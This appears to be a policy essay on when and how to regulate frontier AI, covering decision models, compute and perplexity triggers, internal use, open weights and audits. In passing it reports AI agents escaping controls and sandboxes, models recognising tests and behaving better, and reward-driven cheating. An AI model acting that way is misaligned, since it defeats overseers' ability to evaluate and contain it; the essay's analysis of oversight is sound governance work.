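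Supporters of waiting can fairly cite the postponed duties as an example of premature law. Legislators set the dates before anyone knew in detail how to comply, and companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than necessary. But legislators corrected the timetable before the duties applied, while the owners of China's tutoring companies got no such relief. The postponement makes later deadlines somewhat less credible, so companies have less reason to prepare for them. It does not show whether the duties would reduce harm, and it provides little evidence about frontier models, which have separate duties under the Act.

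### A model of the choice

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a government can adopt a rule now at cost c or wait. The danger is real with probability p. If it is real and the government waits, society suffers interim damage D and then pays K for a crackdown, which still fails to prevent a share e₂ of the later harm H. The expected cost of waiting is

p × (D + K + e₂H).

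An early rule that hits its target avoids D and K, and leaves a smaller share e₁ of the later harm. With probability m the rule misses, and society suffers everything it would have suffered by waiting. The expected cost of acting early is

c + (1 − m) × p × e₁H + m × p × (D + K + e₂H).

Acting early is therefore cheaper if

c < (1 − m) × p × [D + K + (e₂ − e₁)H].

Take some invented values: p = 0.2, D = 10, K = 20, H = 100, e₁ = 0.1 and e₂ = 0.3. If the rule is certain to hit its target (m = 0), the limit is

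0.2 × (10 + 20 + 20) = 10,

so the government should accept any early rule that costs less than 10. If the rule misses half the time, the limit falls to 5. Doubts about the rule's aim matter as much as doubts about the danger, since halving p would also lower the limit to 5.

The crackdown accounts for only 4 of the 10. Even if a late crackdown cost nothing, an early rule would still be worth up to 6 because it prevents more harm. The modest cost of the 18-day American shutdown is therefore a weak argument for waiting.

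The model treats H as a loss that society can recover from, which makes little sense for irreversible harm. Raising H to 10,000 raises the limit from 10 to 406, and the answer then depends almost entirely on p, which experts disagree about most. The model also assumes that governments crack down only on real dangers. If a government that waits has a 10% chance of cracking down on a technology that turns out to be safe, the expected loss from waiting rises by 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6.

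It also leaves out learning. Suppose the early rule costs 6 and misses half the time. Acting early then has an expected cost of 13 and waiting has one of 12, so waiting is slightly better. But suppose the government prepares, learns in time whether the danger is real, and only then adopts a well-aimed rule, after half the interim damage has occurred. The expected cost is

0.2 × (6 + 5 + 10) = 4.2.

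If the warning has only a 50% chance of coming in time, the expected cost is 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.1. This option still has the lowest cost as long as preparation adds less than 3.9.

### Preparing early and acting on a trigger

The International AI Safety Report, which experts wrote for governments in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Acting on weak evidence may produce useless rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed if AI's abilities improve suddenly.

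If-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, are one response. A developer or government commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to pausing work if they are not. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would need security good enough to prevent theft of the model. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule, because sceptics expect it never to take effect.

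In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, propose a broader strategy in which governments avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the capacity to regulate later. That capacity consists of institutions, legal powers and channels of information (LawAI, 2026). Their case assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what its abilities and risks will be, that governments will inevitably oversee it, and that building the capacity to do so takes years.

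The June order supports the last of these assumptions, since the administration had no procedure ready when it needed one. But it also shows a danger in the strategy. The Commerce Department already had enough power to take two models offline, but it lacked good information and clear criteria, which more power would not have supplied. Governments should therefore gather information first, and attach conditions to any new powers when they create them.

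The need for information became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controls. One of these escapes led to the break-in at Hugging Face. At an event in August, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use AI internally. Such measures would be far less burdensome than restrictions on models, and they would be useful whether or not the worst fears are right.

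LawAI has also published a proposal for "automatability triggers", by two writers who usually disagree about regulation. A law would take effect only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a law on exports of dangerous models would take effect once a tool could identify covered models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model. This would protect small companies from heavy legal costs. But a dangerous model might arrive before a cheap tool for detecting it, when the law would not yet be in effect. The writers expect the two to arrive together, which is plausible for general abilities but far from certain for a specific one. They also admit that a reluctant official could delay the law by not certifying a tool.

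### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Frontier AI changes much faster than nuclear power or short-term rentals did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between April and September 2026. At that pace, New York's 20-month notice period would span around a dozen models. A rule that describes today's models in detail could be obsolete by the time it takes effect, though a long notice period still helps companies prepare.

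Some AI harms could also be permanent. Germany could in principle have restarted its reactors, and Anthropic's users got their models back, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, an engineered virus or an AI system that has escaped human control. Among the earlier cases, only a nuclear accident would be nearly as hard to undo. The possibility of permanent harm strengthens the argument for acting before the harm is certain, but only when people can at least describe how that harm would happen, since otherwise the same reasoning would justify banning almost anything.

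American politicians and companies often say that regulating AI would hand the lead to China. Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that such leads are too short to be worth the risk, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

But rapid spread also weakens the case for acting alone. If foreign companies will soon have the same abilities, a strict American rule may only delay the harm, much as bitcoin mining recovered outside China. In the model, rivals push e₁ closer to e₂, because even an early rule leaves most of the later harm. With e₁ at 0.25, the limit falls from 10 to 7. A lead of a few months could also matter more than Abiri allows if AI speeds up AI research, since the lead might then grow. The threat from rivals is therefore a better reason to seek common rules, or rules that slow development only slightly,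 than to have no rules.

### Compute thresholds, tests and incidents

A trigger for intervention needs to detect dangerous models early and be hard to manipulate. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, so the law can apply before a model exists.

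Training compute has become a poor guide to ability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). These included some of the most capable models in the world. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

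Since June 2026 Anthropic has wanted to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. This would help only for a while. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of this decline. The lower threshold would also cover more small developers. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for making training data. A threshold based on a company's total compute might therefore last longer than one based on a single training run.

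Tests of dangerous abilities measure something much closer to the harm. But they can miss things. Thousands of hours of testing missed the bypass that Amazon found in Fable 5. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Many tests take place shortly before release, but they would have to come before internal use to catch a danger that arises inside the company. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was using an internal model well ahead of anything it had released.

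Incidents provide the most convincing evidence, but it arrives later than other kinds. A major incident can also provoke an overreaction, as Fukushima did in Germany, so minor incidents are more useful triggers. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A government could set a rule in advance requiring such a pause after an incident, but companies would then have a reason to hide incidents unless inspectors could discover them independently.

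### The proposed limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested a different trigger. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if there were four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

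Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without these details, a company could abandon its promise as soon as a rival pulled ahead.

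Loss is useful as a warning sign because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not max out as ordinary tests do, and is available before the later stages of training, which may bring out dangerous behaviour. In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it had three drawbacks when used as a limit.

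The most serious problem is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. The table compares four OpenAI models, using figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's article. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
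| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He adds that companies train on different data and divide text into different units, so one company's loss is hard to compare with another's.

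Kaplan also objects that companies could easily manipulate the measure. A developer could adjust the end of pretraining so that the loss looked worse while the finished product stayed just as good. To look worse on tests of ability, it would have to sell a weaker product or lie. This argument is good for models on sale but weaker for models that a company keeps for its own research, which have no customers to notice a poor score.

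Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. As evidence, he cites misbehaviour scores for four recent Claude models, which fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the most capable, Fable 5.2. Better pretraining therefore seems to go with better behaviour. But four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. He also acknowledges OpenAI's finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

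The objection about reinforcement learning rules out loss as the only limit, but doesn't rule it out as an early warning. Kaplan himself would keep it alongside tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports giving outside evaluators access similar to employees' and pausing for several days before a company uses a new model in its own research.

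Combining triggers catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. Suppose one trigger catches 60% of dangerous models and another catches 80%, each wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their errors are unrelated. Together they catch

1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 92%

of dangerous models, but they also flag 19% of safe ones. That rate would be tolerable if crossing a trigger started a short review with a deadline, and much too high if it took the model offline.

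## What form an intervention on frontier AI should take

Besides setting a trigger for when to act, a government has to choose whom the rule binds, at what stage of a model's life it applies, what procedure to use and which partners to work with. The earlier cases offer good guidance on whom to hold responsible, but almost none on models that developers never release.

### Models, developers, uses or chips

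The American order of June 2026 applied to two named models. One advantage of regulating models is that the developer does the compliance work, rather than the businesses that use the model. But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a model is a poor basis for a law. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software, so officials would have to decide which changes create a new model. If the law depended on training compute, they would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. If it applied to any model with a known dangerous property, developers would have a reason not to look for such properties.

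Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might have a highly capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the AI developer rather than each model. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They compare this to banking, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. An AI developer would regularly report what new abilities it had found and how it had tested for them, and nobody would have to define what counts as a new model.

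The earlier cases support this choice fairly strongly, since firms complied fastest where the rules applied to only a few identifiable companies. They also show how firms try to escape a category, as Ant Group did when it dropped "Financial" from its name. Spending is harder to disguise than a name, but a developer could divide it among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

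A bigger weakness is that dangerous abilities become cheap. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball expected the cost of a given ability to fall about tenfold within a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop now would cost $10 million in two years, far below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to risks from models behind the frontier. Regulating developers gives a government early warning of new abilities but cannot contain them for long.

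Rules on how AI is used target harms directly and leave developers free to experiment. They suit harms that arise in one setting, such as unfair lending, but can become very broad when applied to general-purpose AI. A Texas bill considered in early 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Users are also unlikely to detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Enforcement could also be hard, since New York failed to police short-term rentals one host at a time and frontier AI has far more users than New York had hosts.

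The remaining target is computing hardware. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so chip makers and cloud providers are a chokepoint. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have covered frontier models, chips and cloud services. But chips have many harmless uses, and a cloud company cannot tell from a customer's bill whether a model is dangerous. The main duties should therefore fall on developers. Hardware records are more useful for finding developers who have not come forward and for enforcing orders against those who ignore them.

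### Training, internal use or release

Release is the easiest stage to regulate because everyone can then see the product. The American AI Security Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, targets this stage. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, it would make developers give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release, so the agency could test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A company that kept a model for internal use could avoid such a review.

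AI companies could realistically decide to keep their strongest models for internal use only. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. These are insiders' accounts rather than published test results. But Anthropic said in response that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is the main point for regulators.

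A strict rule at release could make matters worse by giving companies a reason to use their most dangerous models only internally. They would comply with the rule while the risk moved out of officials' sight, much as Chinese tutoring moved into private homes. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how an internal model whose aims differ from its developer's might help build the next model or run the systems meant to detect intruders. One flaw could then spread to everything the company makes.

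California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations went further in a September letter, asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits and closer examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally (ARI, 2026).

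Regulators could also start earlier, at training. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points to American nuclear regulation, under which a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. This approach is harder to apply to AI because developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, whereas a reactor's design shows roughly what the reactor will do. A bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), would run into this problem because inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden ability from a training plan.

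It makes sense for duties to become stricter as a model gets closer to public release. A developer could notify the government of a large training run and protect the model against theft. It could then test the model in isolation before giving staff or AI agents general access, and face a fuller review before release. Stopping a model before release takes nothing away from outside customers, whereas the June order took away a product that people had begun to use. The developer would still lose research time, and none of the earlier cases helps to measure how much.

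### Data centres stay, weights travel

A data centre for frontier training is more like a nuclear plant than a bitcoin mine, because it is hard to split into many small sites. It draws enormous amounts of electricity, and its chips have to exchange data constantly while they train a model. Bitcoin machines work independently, so miners could scatter them among warehouses and remote dams. Large-scale secret training should therefore be harder than secret mining, but so much mining survived China's ban that governments should be cautious about relying on this. Companies can also build new data centres abroad, even if they cannot move existing ones.

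Nobody can recall the trained parameters, or weights, of an open model once they are released, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Ball notes that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with little computing power, and that the developer usually cannot monitor how they use it. In 2025 he thought that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change.

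Many American companies already depend on Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairs of two House committees cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples in a report on 20 November 2026, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. The chairs call this reliance a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

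Restricting American closed models would probably increase this use, by an amount that depends on how broad the restriction was and how long it lasted. While Fable 5 was offline, many of its users moved to an older Anthropic model, so a short review of one model would probably drive few customers to Chinese models. A licensing system that delayed every strong American model or raised its price could drive away many more. If the chairs are right about how hard Chinese models are to remove, those customers would be slow to return.

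Open models also limit what a restriction can achieve. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in January and an open model matches it in September. Blocking the closed model keeps the ability from the public for eight months at most. That delay could still be very valuable, but only if companies use that time to fix their software, which is why Anthropic first gave Mythos to people who defend computer systems.

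Congress has mostly treated open models as a matter of competition with China. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese open-weight models. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Both bills could change whose models Americans use, but a dangerous American open model would be just as hard to recall as a Chinese one.

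### Fair procedure, and when to suspend it

The June order is an example of a government acting without a law designed for the purpose. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) takes no position on whether the order was wise, but criticises officials for improvising with legally doubtful powers and giving Anthropic no due process. Mark and Scher think American courts would require new legislation before an agency could run an approval system for AI, because judges expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of such economic and political importance.

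Free speech law is another obstacle. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher conclude that the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not model weights, and that a well-designed approval system would survive. They worry more that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

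The cases suggest that an intervention needs several safeguards besides legal authority. The most direct evidence is for a right to be heard, because the lack of a proper hearing helped make Germany's order against the Biblis plant unlawful. Alibaba's share price is less conclusive evidence for publishing criteria and penalties. The experience of India's gaming companies shows that notice helps only if it includes a date. A company also needs to know what it must do to have its product allowed again. Japan's nuclear regulator set standards that an owner could meet to restart a reactor, but China gave studios no comparable standards when it froze games licences.

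The voluntary framework that followed Executive Order 14409 lacks most of these safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the NSA both sets the classified standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, independently assess models. Security agencies would still make the final decision. The assessments would take extra time, but the centres already have the secure buildings and technical staff.

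Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a working jailbreak, or the exact questions in a test for hacking ability, would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Publishing the kinds of ability a test covers, the deadline for a decision or how to appeal does not carry those risks. When officials cannot publish evidence, they can still show it to company staff with security clearances.

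An intervention with immediate effect is justified if no milder step would work and either serious harm could happen during a notice period or a warning would give someone time to copy or hide a model. Germany's first reactor closures fail this test because nothing about the reactors had changed. The June order is less clear-cut because officials did not yet know how far the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards went.

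An order issued without notice should also expire quickly unless the government justifies it. Federal courts already limit temporary restraining orders in this way. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts at most 14 days, and a judge can extend it once for good reason. Under a similar rule, the government would have had to justify its order against Anthropic to a judge or withdraw it sooner. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A time limit would be important there, because if shutdown orders never expired, companies would in effect be operating under a licence that officials could revoke at will.

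### Disclosure, audits and licences

Existing American laws on frontier AI rely on disclosure, while several federal proposals go further.

| Measure | Main duty or power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 2027 |
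| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Similar, with outside audits | Enacted July 2026; first duties start January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and transparency reports | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA access to models before release | Introduced in the House, September 2026 |
| Senate draft | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation, September 2026 |

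Disclosure costs little and does not require officials to predict which model will be dangerous, but what companies disclose may contain little useful information. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but it has no realistic way to demand a better document.

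Audits could fix this if the auditors are independent. In Illinois the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. He prefers the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would give a federal agency $100 million a year and the power to license auditors and set minimum standards for what companies publish. But he notes that a company might be able to hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the recommendations.

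According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into a bill within seven weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment, which is broader than a review at release.

Licensing is the strongest option, because a company may not proceed until the government approves. The Senate draft comes close to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft combines a power to block models with a duty of care. Under that duty, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The "reasonable steps" wording proved weak in Australia's social media law. Demanding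 proof would make the American version stronger only if officials can judge the proof and the penalty is large enough to matter to the biggest companies.

Federal law might also override state laws. The Great American AI Act would suspend state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, which could include all three in the table, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Senate draft would override state laws too. Companies can fairly complain that state rules are inconsistent, since legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills by March 2026. Bullock would accept federal duties that replaced equivalent state ones, but he thinks courts would read this draft as overriding more than that, and he opposes it as written. Replacing the state duties makes sense only if the federal ones are at least as strong and start before the state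 laws lapse.

Mills reported on 20 September that the American AI Security Act and several earlier proposals had not reached a floor vote. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### One government, several, or the companies themselves

The United States can do a lot alone, because American companies make the most capable closed models. It cannot stop development elsewhere, just as China could not stop bitcoin mining abroad. Foreign developers would gain customers if American companies had to stop, although AI has no fixed reward for the remaining competitors to divide, as bitcoin mining does.

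An agreement among several states would reduce this problem. Inspectors could check compliance at large data centres and in the concentrated chip industry. But each intervention in the earlier cases was made by a single government, so those cases offer no evidence on whether such a treaty would hold. The Great American AI Act takes a modest first step by directing federal agencies to form coalitions with allied governments on research and technical standards. Those coalitions would leave out China, whose developers are the main reason to want a treaty.

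Companies could also agree among themselves, as OpenAI's leaders proposed in November. This could be quick, but competitors who jointly restrict what they make may break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Antitrust law forbids agreements rather than similar opinions, so the subscribers will have to show more than public statements. A signed pact to limit new models would be much easier to challenge in court.

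Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's had said safety work need not wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share information about jailbreaks, which Ball suggests a government agency or an authorised private body could pass between them. A joint halt to training is much riskier without a law behind it. If a statute told each company to stop, the companies would not need an agreement, and none could gain by continuing to train while the others stopped.

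### Gaming and the burden on small firms

A drawback of published criteria is that companies can stay just within the limits. Many New York hosts did this by switching to stays of 30 nights, which the city had always allowed. If a developer kept a model just under a limit on hacking ability, the model might be nearly as dangerous to the public as one just over it.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms that learn by trial and error how closely to follow a rule. When the rule was precise and machine-readable rather than vague, the share of firms that ended up just inside the legal limit rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and the model's index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. Harm fell back to 0.177 when the simulated regulator made its audits less predictable and intervened at signs of actual harm, without increasing the expected number of audits.

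Nearly all of that improvement came from the power to respond to harm. In a separate set of runs, harm was 0.177 with both changes, 0.179 without the unpredictable audits and 0.197 without the power to respond to harm. He chose the firms' costs and options, so the numbers are not estimates for any real industry. But the simulation shows that precise rules can encourage gaming even when firms are no cleverer than a simple learning program.

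Officials could publish the duties and procedures, vary the tests, and add a general duty to prevent catastrophic harm that applies even to a company that has passed every test. This would be a better remedy than making the rules vague again, which would bring back the uncertainty that hurt China's start-ups. The general duty would also create some uncertainty, but officials could limit it by explaining their decisions.

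Another objection is that audits burden small companies more, because an audit costs much the same whatever the size of the firm. A $3 million audit adds 0.3% to the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year and 15% to the budget of one that spends $20 million. The usual reply is to exempt small firms. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly American users, counted across affiliated companies so that a business could not avoid it by splitting up. However, a laboratory that kept its best model to itself could have no users and little revenue, so spending on research is the better measure for internal use.

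Even if small firms are exempt, investors may avoid them, as in China after 2021, because they don't know how regulators will treat the firms once they grow. Publishing the threshold at which the rules apply, with a transition period for firms that cross it, would let investors know in advance. Firms exempt from audits and paperwork could still be subject to emergency orders, so that regulators could make even a company with 20 employees take down a model that can design a dangerous virus.
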